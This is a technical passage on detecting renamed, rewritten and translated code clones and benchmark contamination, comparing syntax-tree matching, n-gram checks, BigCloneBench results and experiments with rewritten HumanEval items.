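A detector can catch renamed copies without a syntax tree. *Code Similarities Beyond Copy & Paste* (Juergens, Deissenboeck and Hummel, 2010) reports that token-based detectors can ignore renaming, and that tree-based ones can also ignore optional keywords and brackets. If an n-gram check replaced every variable in `sum_n` and its renamed copy with one placeholder, all 13 windows would match again. A developer could do this with a lexer and no parser. The main reasons to use trees are therefore that they divide code into natural units, such as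 loops and functions, and allow a score that tolerates small edits.

### Similarity scores for the running example

Baxter's formula, 2*S* / (2*S* + *L* + *R*), gives such a score. The counts below follow Python's grammar but leave out operators, the outer `Module` node and the markers that show whether the code reads or writes a name. A node counts as shared if it and all the nodes above it have counterparts of the same type, in the same order, in the other tree. Counted this way, `sum_n` has 21 nodes, one more than in the simplified tree, because Python puts an `arguments` node above the parameter.

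| Compared with `sum_n` | Nodes | *S* | *L* | *R* | Similarity | 13-grams kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variables renamed | 21 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 of 13 |
| `print` line added | 25 | 21 | 0 | 4 | 0.91 | 11 of 13 |
| `for` loop | 19 | 8 | 13 | 11 | 0.40 | 0 of 13 |
| Formula | 11 | 4 | 17 | 7 | 0.25 | 0 of 13 |
| Factorial (a different task) | 21 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 of 13 |

The renamed copy is the only one of the four rewrites that the tree match finds and the n-gram check misses. Both methods find the copy with the `print` line if the tree threshold is 0.9. That copy scored 0.93 on the simplified tree but slightly lower here, because Python wraps a standalone call in an extra `Expr` node. Both methods miss the `for` loop and the formula.

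If nodes must match in position, the formula's tree shares only the function, the argument list, the parameter and the `return` with the original. Ignoring position would add two names and two constants, raising *S* to 8 and the similarity to 0.5, which is still far below any threshold a detector would normally use.

The factorial gets a perfect score because its only structural difference from `sum_n` is an operator, and this count excludes operators. With operators included, the factorial scores 0.96 and the copy with the `print` line scores 0.92. A detector that works on Python's own trees has to include operators, or it will treat a sum and a product as the same program.

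### Eight rewrites compared

The next table shows the results of applying eight rewrites to `sum_n`, one at a time. The n-gram check succeeds if the original and rewritten functions share at least one 13-gram, and the tree match succeeds if their whole-function similarity is at least 0.9.

| Rewrite | 13-grams kept | Tree similarity | Still found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reformatting | 13 of 13 | 1.00 | both |
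| Renaming the variables | 0 of 13 | 1.00 | tree match |
| Swapping the two opening assignments | 1 of 13 | 1.00 | both |
| Replacing the loop with a comprehension | 0 of 13 | 0.22 | neither |
| Moving the loop into a helper function | 1 of 13 | 0.79 | n-gram check |
| Changing the algorithm (formula) | 0 of 13 | 0.25 | neither |
| Translating into C | 0 of 13 | no common node types | neither |
| Commenting out (quoted as a block) | 13 of 13 | no tree | n-gram check |

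Comments added during reformatting can make the n-gram check miss a copy, even when the check splits code into proper tokens, because a comment between two lines interrupts every n-gram that spans them. Renaming does not affect the tree match, even in the worst case Li and colleagues simulate, where random eight-character strings replace the identifiers.

Swapping `total = 0` and `i = 1` leaves the tree unchanged only because both statements have the same shape. In general, moving a statement of *m* nodes within a function of *N* nodes lowers an order-sensitive score to 1 − *m*/*N*, which matters little in a long function. The swap has a larger effect under consistent renaming, because it changes the order in which the variables get their numbers. This alters five of the eight variable references in `sum_n` and lowers the score to 0.76. Deckard's node counts ignore order. According to Juergens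 and colleagues, detectors based on program dependence graphs, which link each statement to those whose results it uses, can also handle reordering. The n-gram check only just detects the swapped version, because the text from `while` to the end of the function is exactly 13 tokens long.

A comprehension is Python's short form for building a list with a loop:

```python
def sum_n(n):
    return sum([i for i in range(1, n + 1)])
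```

The comprehension follows much the same steps as the `for` loop, but their trees have little in common. Python's grammar has separate node types for a `for` statement and the `for` clause of a comprehension, although programmers write both with the same words. Both versions contain the 11-token run `for i in range(1, n + 1)`, so an 8-gram check would match them, while a tree match on whole functions would not. A tree detector that also compares small subtrees could find the shared `range` call, but that call occurs in very many unrelated programs.

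Splitting a function keeps most of the code but changes its boundaries:

```python
def add_up(n, total, i):
    while i <= n:
        total += i
        i += 1
    return total

def sum_n(n):
    return add_up(n, 0, 1)
```

The helper shares 15 nodes with the original, too few for a threshold of 0.9. Subtree hashing would still find the loop, an unchanged subtree of ten nodes, if the user had set the minimum size to ten or lower. In a longer function, each part may be large enough to match by itself.

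Translation defeats the tree match more completely, because each language has its own grammar and node types, which a detector would first have to map to a common set. Even different releases of Python can produce different trees for the same code. Python 3.8 replaced the separate nodes for numbers and strings with a single `Constant` node, so anyone building an index has to parse the benchmark and the corpus in the same way. Translation also breaks up the text that an n-gram check would match. A direct translation of `sum_n` into C that keeps the variable names shares no run longer than three tokens with the original, because C adds types, brackets and semicolons. Code that is valid in both languages, as much C code is in C++, needs no translation, so the n-gram check still finds it.

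A tree match misses commented-out code because the parser drops comments, or keeps a quoted block as one string. A check that reads the file as plain text still finds a function inside a quoted block. If the programmer puts a `#` before every line, the longest unbroken run of matching tokens is the six-token function header, so a 13-gram check misses the function unless it removes punctuation first. A tree detector could recover some of this code by stripping the comment marks and trying to parse what remains.

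Somebody who rewrites code on purpose will probably combine several of these changes. If they also renamed the variables, every entry in the 13-gram column would fall to zero and the tree scores would stay the same. Tree matching is therefore more useful than the single row for renaming suggests, though it does not help with comprehensions, new algorithms or translations.

More normalisation could fix some of the failures. Juergens and colleagues think tools could in principle compensate for different control constructs and for different ways of dividing up the same algorithm. One method is to convert programs into an intermediate representation with a standard control flow. For instance, a tool might turn every `for` loop into a `while` loop before comparing trees. But each such rule also makes more independently written programs look the same.

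### Why no test finds all semantic clones and only those

No amount of normalisation can make a detector perfect on Type-4 clones. Suppose an algorithm could take any two programs and always decide correctly whether they compute the same function. Choose any program, called `program` here, and any input `data` for it, and write two functions:

```python
def f(n):
    program(data)
    return n * (n + 1) // 2

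def g(n):
    return n * (n + 1) // 2
```

If `program(data)` eventually finishes, `f` and `g` return the same result for every *n*. If it runs forever, `f` never returns anything. The algorithm's answer for `f` and `g` would therefore show whether `program(data)` finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program and input, so the algorithm cannot exist.

No algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two compute the same function. A syntactic test is an algorithm that always stops with an answer, so it must miss some equivalent pairs or flag some that are not equivalent. The proof doesn't use syntax trees, so it also applies to learned encoders and to language models that judge pairs of programs.

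A detector can easily find all Type-4 clones by flagging every pair, or avoid false matches by flagging only programs whose trees agree in every name and value, as long as both programs use the same libraries. A useful detector has to accept some missed clones and some false matches, and the proof doesn't show how many.

A tree match misses the formula for `sum_n` because the formula and the loop have different trees. Undecidability is not the reason here either, since induction proves that the two agree for positive whole numbers. Running both programs on a finite set of inputs, with a time limit, is a decidable alternative and much closer to how benchmarks grade answers. It would normally accept the formula, even though the two programs disagree on some negative numbers.

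### Short functions coincide by chance

A small task allows few sensible programs, and ignoring names leaves fewer still. If a share *p*ᵢ of programmers would write tree *i*, two of them working independently produce the same tree with probability

*P* = *p*₁² + *p*₂² + *p*₃² + …

The number of possible trees matters less than how strongly programmers favour a few of them.

*OverCode* (Glassman, Scott and colleagues, 2015) provides data for estimating *P*. It describes a tool that groups correct solutions from an online Python course. The tool standardises the layout, runs each solution on a test input and gives the same name to variables that take the same sequence of values. It then groups solutions that have the same set of lines, in any order. One exercise asked students to raise a number to a power by repeated multiplication. Of the 3,842 solutions, 1,534 fell into the largest group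 and 374 into the next. Those two groups alone make *P* at least 0.17, so two solutions drawn at random would match at least about one time in six.

That figure is only a rough guide to tree matching. The tool ignores line order, unlike most tree comparisons, but it distinguishes `1` from `1.0`, unlike a tree with placeholders. The students also attended the same lectures, so their solutions may be more alike than those of unrelated programmers. Extra normalisation can erase differences between solutions. A single rule that replaced one expression with an equivalent one merged the two largest groups into one of 1,908, which raises the lower bound on *P* to 0.25.

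Agreement between solutions falls quickly as tasks get harder. For an exercise on differentiating polynomials, Glassman and colleagues found that the largest group of matching solutions had 22 members, while 959 solutions matched no other. Huang, Piech and colleagues, in *Syntactic and Functional Variability of a Million Code Submissions* (2013), found over half a million different syntax trees among about a million submissions to 42 exercises. The submissions averaged 16 lines. On one exercise, the 30 most common trees would have covered fewer than 16% of the students. Many of these submissions were wrong, which adds to the variety, but even short programs for the same exercise can have many different trees.

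Juergens and colleagues tested a somewhat larger task. They asked about 400 computer science students, in supervised teams, to write a Java function that sorts email addresses into valid and invalid ones. The 109 solutions that passed the tests had between 8 and 55 statements. Deckard could process 50 of them, which form 1,225 pairs. It reported about ten pairs (0.8%) as full clones at a similarity of 0.95, and about one (0.1%) at a similarity of 1. A tree match between two programs of this size is therefore fairly good evidence that one derives from the other, unless a common template explains the match. The low match rate also means that tree matching will hardly ever find an independent solution to the same task.

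*A Study of the Uniqueness of Source Code* (Gabel and Su, 2010) measured how often code matches by coincidence at different lengths. For 6,000 open-source projects with 420 million lines in total, it calculated the share of each project's tokens that lay in a run also found elsewhere. It excluded duplicate files and files with the same name to focus on accidental similarity. The study compared runs of tokens instead of trees, but it repeated the measurement with identifiers consistently replaced, which removes roughly the differences that a tree match ignores. The table gives the median share per project.

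| Run length | C, names kept | C, names replaced | Java, names kept | Java, names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 tokens | 63.3% | 98.3% | 69.5% | 98.2% |
| 20 tokens | 7.8% | 59.5% | 9.6% | 72.2% |
| 35 tokens | 4.1% | 14.8% | 3.9% | 23.0% |
| 77 tokens | 2.0% | 4.5% | 1.8% | 4.9% |

At 20 tokens, ignoring names makes a match about seven times as common. By 77 tokens, most of the accidental matches are gone, and Gabel and Su interpret the rest as mainly deliberate copying. `sum_n` has 25 tokens, which puts it in the range where ignoring names reduces precision the most. Training corpora today are also far larger than 420 million lines, so a short solution has many more chances to match unrelated code.

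Dema, Karkare and colleagues, a working group on similarity in student programs, point out that boilerplate and code supplied with an assignment are always alike and give no reason for suspicion. The same applies to each HumanEval item's header, which everyone who attempts the item starts with. A detector should leave this shared code out of the score, especially for short functions, where the header accounts for a large share of the nodes.

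Whether a coincidental match is a false alarm depends on whether the developer is looking for copied code or for exposure to the task. A match between two students' power functions is a false alarm only in a search for copied code, while the match between `sum_n` and the factorial is a false alarm in either search. These cases can't be told apart from the trees alone, so a developer who finds a match on a short function also has to check what each program is for.

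## How detectors score on collections of known clones

To measure how often rewrites defeat detectors in real code, researchers run the detectors on collections of code in which the clones are already labeled. The best known is BigCloneBench, which contains Java functions from 25,000 open-source projects.

### BigCloneBench and its similarity bands

Older collections, such as the one that came out of Bellon's 2002 experiment, contained only clones that existing detectors had reported. A new detector got no credit for finding clones that the old ones had missed. In 2014, Svajlenko, Islam and colleagues, in *Towards a Big Data Curated Benchmark of Inter-Project Code Clones*, avoided this by gathering functions according to what they do. They chose ten common tasks, such as copying a file or performing a bubble sort, and followed the same steps for each:

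1. Write a specification of the task and collect a few sample functions from the web.
2. Search 24 million functions for keywords or code patterns typical of the task. For bubble sort, they searched for code that moves an array element into the neighbouring position.
3. Have a judge mark each function found as meeting the specification or not.
4. Count every two functions that meet the specification as a clone pair, and every sample function together with a rejected function as a non-clone pair.

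For bubble sort, the judge accepted 163 functions and rejected 388. Adding the 14 samples to the accepted functions gives 177 functions, which form 177 × 176 / 2 = 15,576 clone pairs. Pairing each sample with each rejected function gives another 14 × 388 = 5,432 non-clone pairs. In this way, 216 hours of judging produced over six million clone pairs, although nobody compared the two functions in any pair. The number of clone pairs grows with the square of the number of functions, so the largest task, copying a file, accounts for 77% of the clone pairs in the first release.

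A program then sorted the clone pairs by type. Svajlenko and colleagues saw no agreed border between Type 3 and Type 4, so they divided the pairs that were neither Type 1 nor Type 2 by similarity. To measure it, they calculated the share of each function's normalised code that also appears in the other function, and used the lower of the two shares.

The next table shows the bands and pair counts in a larger version with 43 tasks, which Svajlenko and Roy used in *Evaluating Clone Detection Tools with BigCloneBench* (2015).

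| Band | Similarity | Clone pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | identical after layout changes | 35,787 |
| Type-2 | identical after renaming | 4,573 |
| Very strongly Type-3 | 90% to under 100% | 4,156 |
| Strongly Type-3 | 70% to under 90% | 14,997 |
| Moderately Type-3 | 50% to under 70% | 79,756 |
| Weakly Type-3 or Type-4 | under 50% | 7,729,291 |

By this measure, the copy of `sum_n` with the `print` line would be strongly Type-3, at 86%, and the version with a `for` loop moderately Type-3, at 57%. The lowest band holds 98% of the pairs, so any average over the whole collection mostly reflects performance on that band.

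### Recall by clone type

Svajlenko and Roy ran ten detectors with settings an experienced user might choose. They counted a clone pair as detected if the reported lines covered at least 70% of each function. The table gives recall for Deckard, which counts node types in syntax trees, and NiCad, which compares lines after parsing. It also includes Duplo, which matches only unchanged text and is therefore the closest of the ten to an n-gram check.

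| Band | Deckard | NiCad | Duplo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | 60% | 100% | 89% |
| Type-2 | 58% | 100% | 74% |
| Very strongly Type-3 | 62% | 100% | 46% |
| Strongly Type-3 | 31% | 95% | 8% |
| Moderately Type-3 | 12% | 1% | 0% |
| Weakly Type-3 or Type-4 | 1% | 0% | 0% |

NiCad found 85% of the clones that were between 70% and 75% similar, but only 10% of those between 65% and 70%. The drop is due more to the setting than to the method, since Svajlenko and Roy had configured NiCad to require 70% similarity. They note that a much lower threshold might find more of the clones but would also produce many false alarms, because the tools have no information about what the code does.

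Deckard's recall declines more gradually, from 75% for clones at least 95% similar to 24% between 70% and 75% and 10% between 50% and 55%. It also missed 40% of the Type-1 clones, which is more surprising because their trees should be identical. Svajlenko and Roy attribute this to its parser, which supports only Java 1.4 and so lacks many features that later code uses. They also tested the tools on artificial clones with a single edit each, and Deckard found 37% to 39% of every clone type. If it had trouble with particular edits, its recall would have varied more between types.

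A very rough correction for parsing failures assumes that they explain all the missing Type-1 clones and are equally common in every band. On these assumptions, Deckard could process about 60% of the pairs, and among those it found nearly all the Type-2 clones, about half of the strongly Type-3 clones and a fifth of the moderately Type-3 ones. These estimates fit the earlier derivation better than the raw figures do, because a tree match should be affected by changed statements but not by renaming. They also show how much a tree-based search depends on its parser.

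Duplo found 74% of the Type-2 clones, although it treats any changed name as a difference. Most of these clones must therefore contain a long stretch with no changed names, unlike the worked example, where renaming two variables left no 13-gram intact. An n-gram check would probably find many of them too. However, 83% of the Type-2 pairs in the first release came from the file-copying task, so the result may not hold for other code. It is also weak evidence about code in which somebody has renamed every variable on purpose. When Svajlenko and Roy counted a clone as found only if the report included the renamed part, Duplo's recall on artificial Type-2 clones was zero.

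Deckard's recall for very strongly Type-3 clones was 76% when both functions came from the same project and 46% when they came from different projects. NiCad found all of these clones in both cases. The different-project results are more relevant here because copies of a benchmark solution in training data will usually be in a different project from the original.

SourcererCC and Oreo are often compared with tree-based detectors, though neither is one. SourcererCC compares tokens. Oreo (Saini, Farmahinifarahani and colleagues, 2018) combines machine learning with software metrics, and its developers designed it for what they call the "Twilight Zone" between Type 3 and Type 4. *Exploring the Effectiveness of Abstract Syntax Tree Patterns for Algorithm Recognition* (Neumüller, Straub and colleagues, 2026) gives the recall of both tools for six algorithms in BigCloneBench. The results for the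 two algorithms with the most pairs in the middle bands are as follows.

| Band | SourcererCC, bubble sort | Oreo, bubble sort | SourcererCC, binary search | Oreo, binary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 97% |
| Type-2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| Very strongly Type-3 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 88% |
| Strongly Type-3 | 32% | 93% | 85% | 54% |
| Moderately Type-3 | 1% | 26% | 11% | 4% |
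| Weakly Type-3 or Type-4 | 0% | 3% | 0% | 1% |

The better tool for strongly Type-3 clones depends on which algorithm the clones implement, so a single recall figure for a detector can be misleading. Below 70% similarity, both tools miss most clones of either algorithm. Oreo's best result in the lowest similarity band was 49%, for functions that test whether a text is a palindrome.

Nearly all these figures leave out short functions. Svajlenko and Roy used only clones with at least 6 lines and 50 tokens, and Neumüller and colleagues applied the same token limit to the clone detectors. That limit leaves only 36 of the 22,366 pairs of functions that compute Fibonacci numbers, and 10 of the 253 pairs that compute the greatest common divisor. Entry-level benchmarks include many tasks like these, so high recall on longer Type-2 clones doesn't show that a detector would report a renamed copy of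 a typical solution.

### Learned detectors and unreliable labels

Neural detectors appear to do far better on BigCloneBench. ASTNN, the network that encodes a function statement by statement, achieved an F1 score of about 0.94. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* into one number,

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

which is high only if both are high. As the collection consists almost entirely of pairs with little shared syntax, such a score suggests that ASTNN can recognise Type-4 clones, provided that the labels are right and the network has learned what the code does.

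A detector may score well on BigCloneBench by relying on identifier names. In *Assessing and Improving an Evaluation Dataset for Detecting Semantic Code Clones*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2022) built a simple model that considers only which identifiers appear in a fragment. It did about as well on BigCloneBench as recent deep-learning detectors. Names often indicate what code does, since Java code that computes an MD5 hash, for example, usually mentions the `MessageDigest` class. But names are also the easiest thing to change in a copy, so Yu and colleagues produced AbsBigCloneBench, a version of the dataset that replaces some type, variable and method names with placeholders.

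A more basic problem is that many of the labels are wrong. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul (2022), in *BigCloneBench Considered Harmful for Machine Learning*, examined a sample of pairs from the lowest band and found that 86% were not clones because the two functions did different things. They urged researchers to stop using the dataset to train models on code similarity. Their follow-up, *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (2025), put the share of mislabelled pairs at 93.9%, or 84.4% on a more cautious count. It also reviewed 179 papers that used BigCloneBench and concluded that misuse of the dataset threatens the validity of the results in most of them.

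The errors come from how BigCloneBench paired functions. A judge decided only whether a function met a task's specification, and a function could meet it while also doing much else. If one function copies a file while making a backup and another copies a file while installing a program, both meet the specification for copying a file. BigCloneBench therefore labels them as clones, although no programmer could use one in place of the other.

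Researchers who trained and tested semantic detectors on the dataset were following its creators' advice, although the title of the 2025 paper calls this misuse. Svajlenko and colleagues, who created the dataset, had described it as "ideal for evaluating semantic clone detectors" and said that no other benchmark for them existed.

A program can also score well on BigCloneBench without comparing any code. According to the follow-up, marking every pair as a clone gives an F1 of 0.984, with a recall of 1 and a precision of about 0.97, the share of labelled pairs that are clones. ASTNN's 0.94 is lower, but the two scores are not directly comparable because researchers normally test learned detectors on samples with a larger share of non-clones.

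The non-clone pairs provide another shortcut. In the first release, every non-clone pair includes one of the 42 sample functions, but fewer than 0.5% of the clone pairs do. A program could score an F1 above 0.99 by memorising the samples and answering "not a clone" whenever it saw one and "clone" otherwise. There is no evidence that ASTNN learned to do this, but a high score on such data doesn't rule it out.

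Learned detectors also lose accuracy on other collections. When researchers trained ASTNN and another neural detector, CCLearner, on BigCloneBench and tested them on solutions from Google Code Jam, a programming contest, both did worse than on BigCloneBench. This may be partly because the two collections define clones differently. Two contest programs count as clones if they solve the same problem, while two BigCloneBench functions need only share one task. The contest definition is closer to what a developer needs when looking for training items that expose a benchmark task.

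The mislabelling matters mainly in the bottom row of the recall tables. If nine in ten of those pairs are not clones, a detector that reports none of them is usually right, so Deckard's 1% recall is not good evidence that tree-based detectors miss Type-4 clones. The syntax trees for `sum_n` are better evidence, because those of the loop and the formula had little in common. The rows above 70% similarity are much more reliable, because those pairs share most of their code even if the functions serve different purposes.

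### Structural patterns written by hand

A general detector compares two complete programs without any information about which parts matter. Someone who understands an algorithm can instead write a pattern for the structure its implementations must contain, and search syntax trees for matches. Neumüller and colleagues built a tool for this and wrote patterns for six algorithms.

The pattern for finding prime factors requires an outer loop whose condition uses `<` or `<=` and an inner loop whose condition uses `%` or `/`. The inner loop must contain an assignment to the variable being divided, with the divisor somewhere on the right-hand side. The pattern labels each variable, so the search can check that the same variable appears in the inner loop's condition and in the assignment, whatever its name. Wildcards skip unrelated statements, and other features let a pattern accept any kind of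 loop, a choice of alternatives, or statements in any order.

Neumüller and colleagues based each pattern on up to three implementations from the web and did not look at the functions in the dataset until they had finished testing. They compared the patterns with a seven-billion-parameter version of Code Llama, a language model from Meta. For each function, they showed the model one correct and one incorrect example, then asked whether the function implemented the algorithm.

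| Algorithm | Pattern precision | Pattern recall | Code Llama precision | Code Llama recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime factors | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Greatest common divisor | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| Fibonacci | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| Palindrome | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Bubble sort | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.97 |
| Binary search | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.98 |

On average, the patterns reached an F1 of 0.74 and Code Llama 0.35. Code Llama found almost all the implementations, but it also accepted many functions that only resembled the algorithm, and it took between 17 and 376 times as long as the patterns. The precision figures are lower bounds because the original keyword search missed some implementations, so a reported function without a label may still be correct. The Code Llama model was small and is several generations old, so its low precision is weak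 evidence of what current language models could do.

The perfect score for Fibonacci was easier to achieve because the dataset contains only very similar recursive versions, and Neumüller and colleagues saw no need to extend the pattern to versions with a loop. The binary search pattern missed 311 of 403 functions, and they suspect this is because their two reference implementations left out a common variant.

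When a pattern's author had thought of enough variants, the pattern found far more clones than general detectors did. Neumüller and colleagues counted a clone pair as found if the pattern matched both functions. For bubble sort, the pattern found 92% of the pairs in the lowest band, while Oreo found 3% and NiCad and SourcererCC found none. The bubble sort labels are probably more reliable than most in that band, since a bubble sort function seldom does anything else. Across the six algorithms, average recall on clone pairs was 0.62 for the patterns and 0.20 for the best of the four clone detectors.

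Syntax trees can therefore help find some Type-4 clones if a person first decides what to look for. For `sum_n`, a pattern could require any loop that repeatedly adds a changing number to a total and then returns the total. It would match both the `while` and `for` versions but not the factorial, which multiplies. It would miss the formula unless the pattern's author listed that as an alternative. Likewise, the bubble sort pattern excludes quicksort by design, although either would solve a benchmark item that asks for a sorted list.

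Someone would have to write and test such a pattern for every benchmark item, which means 164 patterns for HumanEval alone. Many benchmark tasks also have no standard algorithm with a recognisable structure. A match would show only that a training document contains the algorithm, which is not evidence of copying from the benchmark when the algorithm is as common as bubble sort.

### The share of clones in a test collection

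Precision depends on how common clones are in the data, so a precision figure from a test collection does not apply to a training corpus. About 96% of the labelled pairs in BigCloneBench's first release are clones, and test sets for learned detectors often contain clones and non-clones in similar numbers. In a training corpus, hardly any document is a copy of a given benchmark item.

Code Llama's results for binary search show how precision falls when true matches are rare. The model recognised 396 of the 403 implementations but also wrongly accepted 9,226 of the other 57,487 functions, or 16%. With equal numbers of implementations and other functions, the same error rates would give a precision of 86%. Implementations made up only 0.7% of the actual set, so precision was 4%. Copies of a benchmark item would normally make up a far smaller share of a training corpus.

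BigCloneBench is of little use for estimating false alarms on such a corpus. Svajlenko and Roy used it only to measure recall, and they ran the detectors on one task at a time, using only files that contained functions a judge had examined. The detectors never searched the full 25,000 projects, where most of the code is unrelated to any of the tasks and some of it would match by chance.

The labels also don't record whether one function derives from the other. Many Type-1 pairs of this length are probably copies, but the lower bands mix edited copies with programs people wrote independently. A detector's recall on edited copies alone could be higher or lower than its score for the band. To measure that recall, researchers need pairs whose history they know, which they can get by rewriting programs themselves.

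## Experiments that rewrite code or benchmark items on purpose

In the experiments below, researchers made the copies themselves, or asked students or language models to make them.

### Rewritten benchmark items

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, first showed how far rewritten items can raise a model's score without triggering an n-gram check. They worked with HumanEval, with GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For each item they followed the same procedure:

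1. Ask a strong language model, such as GPT-4, to rewrite the item without changing its meaning.
2. Run a contamination check, such as an n-gram check, on the original and the rewrite.
3. If the check finds a match, ask for another rewrite, and drop the item after too many failures.

Under the HumanEval prompt, the model could repeat no more than three consecutive words and had to rename every variable, reword the comments and invent new examples. It also had to change the code's structure, for example by using a different kind of loop, adding a meaningless statement or, where feasible, choosing a different algorithm. A similar prompt produced translations into C, JavaScript, Rust, Go and Java.

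Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned two sizes of Code Llama on the results. The table shows the percentage of HumanEval items that each model solved on the first attempt.

| Fine-tuned on | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.9 | 36.0 |
| HumanEval itself | 100 | 100 |
| Python rewrites | 67.7 | 81.1 |
| C translations | 45.7 | 48.2 |
| Translations into all five languages | 59.8 | 67.1 |

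GPT-4 scored 67.0 on the same test. Results were similar on the other benchmarks. A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model rose from 28.7 to 95.3 on GSM-8K, and from 54.8 to 85.9 on MMLU when both the questions and the answer options had been reworded.

These gains show that a model can learn test answers from rewritten copies, but these models trained on little else, and for MMLU they went through the rewritten test 16 times, whereas a pretraining corpus might contain one such copy among billions of documents. Yang and colleagues also don't report results for a model fine-tuned on unrelated programming exercises. Such training might also have raised the HumanEval score a little, which matters most for the C translations, where the gain was only 12 or 13 points.

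The LLM Decontaminator looks for rewritten copies in two steps. An embedding search retrieves the *k* training samples closest to each benchmark item, and GPT-4 then judges whether each sample could be a rephrased version of the item. The comparison with older checks used sets of 200 pairs, where half the pairs contained an item and its rewrite and the other half were random. The table gives the F1 scores for HumanEval.

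| Version of the items | 10-gram | Embeddings from Code Llama | Embeddings from a general text model | LLM Decontaminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 0.966 | 0.985 | 1 |
| Python rewrites | 0 | 0.903 | 0.938 | 0.995 |
| C translations | 0 | 0.438 | 0.774 | 0.974 |
| JavaScript translations | 0 | 0.503 | 0.788 | 0.980 |

The 10-gram check's scores are zero largely because the procedure was designed to reject any rewrite that such a check could find. The LLM Decontaminator's 0.995 means one error in 200 pairs. But random pairs are easier to reject than those from a search of a real corpus, which gives the judge the most similar samples it can find.

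Yang and colleagues did not test a tree-based detector. Judging by the prompt, such a detector would have found the Python rewrites that changed only names and comments. It would probably also have found those that added a `pass` statement, which would lower the score of `sum_n` only to 0.98. It would have missed most rewrites that used a new loop type or algorithm. Nobody has reported how often GPT-4 made each kind of change, so recall can't be calculated from the prompt alone.

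### Six matches from public training data

The LLM Decontaminator also found matches in public training sets. In a 4-gigabyte sample of the Stack, a large collection of open-source code, it matched 31 of HumanEval's 164 items (18.9%). It matched 26 items in a sample of StarCoder-Data and 14 in a sample of RedPajama, two other pretraining sets. CodeAlpaca, 20,000 instruction samples written by an OpenAI model, contained matches for 21 items (12.8%). Yang and colleagues concluded that synthetic data can unintentionally introduce benchmark items into training sets. They note that the developers of Phi-1, a small model trained partly on synthetic text, had found training samples that were close to HumanEval items but were missed by n-gram checks.

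They print one HumanEval match from each of six datasets, which is enough to try the two methods by hand. In the table below, the 13-gram check covers both the task statement and the code. The tree scores use Baxter's formula and Python's node types as before, and leave out docstrings, type annotations and operators.

| HumanEval item | Matched in | Shared 13-gram | Tree similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
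| `is_happy` | The Stack | yes, in statement and code | 1.00 |
| `iscube` | StarCoder-Data | yes, in statement | 0.31 |
| `fib` | Evol-Instruct-Code | yes, in code | 0.33 |
| `digitSum` | CodeExercise-Python | no | 0.18 |
| `sum_to_n` | CodeAlpaca | no | 0.27 |
| `change_base` | RedPajama | no | 0.30 |

At a threshold of 0.9, the tree match finds only `is_happy`, which the n-gram check also finds. That sample is the original item almost word for word, with added markers for the prompt and the solution. At least one of the 31 matches in the Stack is therefore a copy that the n-gram check can find without the tree match.

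The `iscube` sample turns the item into a bug-spotting exercise. It repeats most of the task statement, including the misspelling "ingeger", so its text clearly comes from HumanEval. The program is different and contains an error, so the syntax trees have little in common.

The two Fibonacci functions are nearly identical, except that the training sample uses `elif` and `else` where HumanEval has separate statements. Python's parser places an `elif` inside the `if` before it, so two thirds of the nodes are in a different part of the tree. Tree edit distance is less affected, because only four edits separate the trees, giving a score of 0.85. Subtree hashing could find the final `return` statement, which is the same 12-node subtree in both functions. But that statement is common in recursive Fibonacci functions, so neither this match nor the n-gram match is good evidence of copying.

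The item `sum_to_n` is the running example under another name. Its reference solution calls Python's `sum`, while the CodeAlpaca sample uses the `for` loop shown earlier with different variable names. The samples for `digitSum` and `change_base` also solve their tasks differently from the reference solutions. Nothing in these three samples suggests that their code came from HumanEval, but training on them still exposes a model to the tasks.

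Yang and colleagues chose these six examples to illustrate their findings, so the examples are not a random sample. Still, they show that "rephrased" can mean anything from a verbatim copy to a separately written program.

### Students disguising a given program

For *Criminal Minds* (2026), Maisch, Schmid and colleagues gave first-year students at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) and at KTH in Stockholm a working program and asked them to make it unrecognisable without breaking it. The program was one of five Java variants of the game Dots and Boxes, each 339 to 382 lines long. Some students could use any method they liked, while the others were told to use language models. A set of 23 tests showed them whether the game still worked.

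The study produced 35 altered programs and tested them only with JPlag, which, like Dolos, compares sequences of structural tokens that leave out names. The altered programs' median similarity to their originals was 79% at KIT and 70% at KTH. Among ten programs that teaching assistants had written independently for the same task, no two were more than 26% similar. Three students got their altered programs below 26%, but only one of those programs still worked fully.

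In their logs, the students most often reported renaming and editing comments or documentation, neither of which affects JPlag. Most students also changed the structure, with changes to the program's decision logic reported in 16 of the 26 logs, but these changes were mostly local and left the rest of the program recognisable. The one student who succeeded restructured the code throughout, choosing and documenting the steps deliberately. Every program with a similarity below 50% took at least an hour.

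At least 15 students used a language model. Some of their programs were among the least similar, but the models often wrote code that was faulty or broke the assignment's rules. Maisch and colleagues suspect that broad requests such as "change everything" led to only small changes, though they did not check what each prompt produced.

A training sample does not have to pass any tests, so the relevant figure for contamination checks is the three of 35 copies that escaped detection. A larger share of rewritten benchmark items would probably escape, because the programs in this experiment were long. Rewriting one loop in a 350-line program leaves most of the code unchanged, but rewriting the loop in `sum_n` lowers the tree similarity to 0.40.

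### Rewriting by language models

Sağlam and Schmid (2025), in *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI*, compared mechanical changes to copied programs with rewriting by GPT-4. Their mechanical attack inserts statements that have no effect, which breaks up the token sequences that the plagiarism detector JPlag matches. The attack reduced the median similarity between copy and original to 5–20%, which in most of the six sets of student work was about the same as for unrelated programs.

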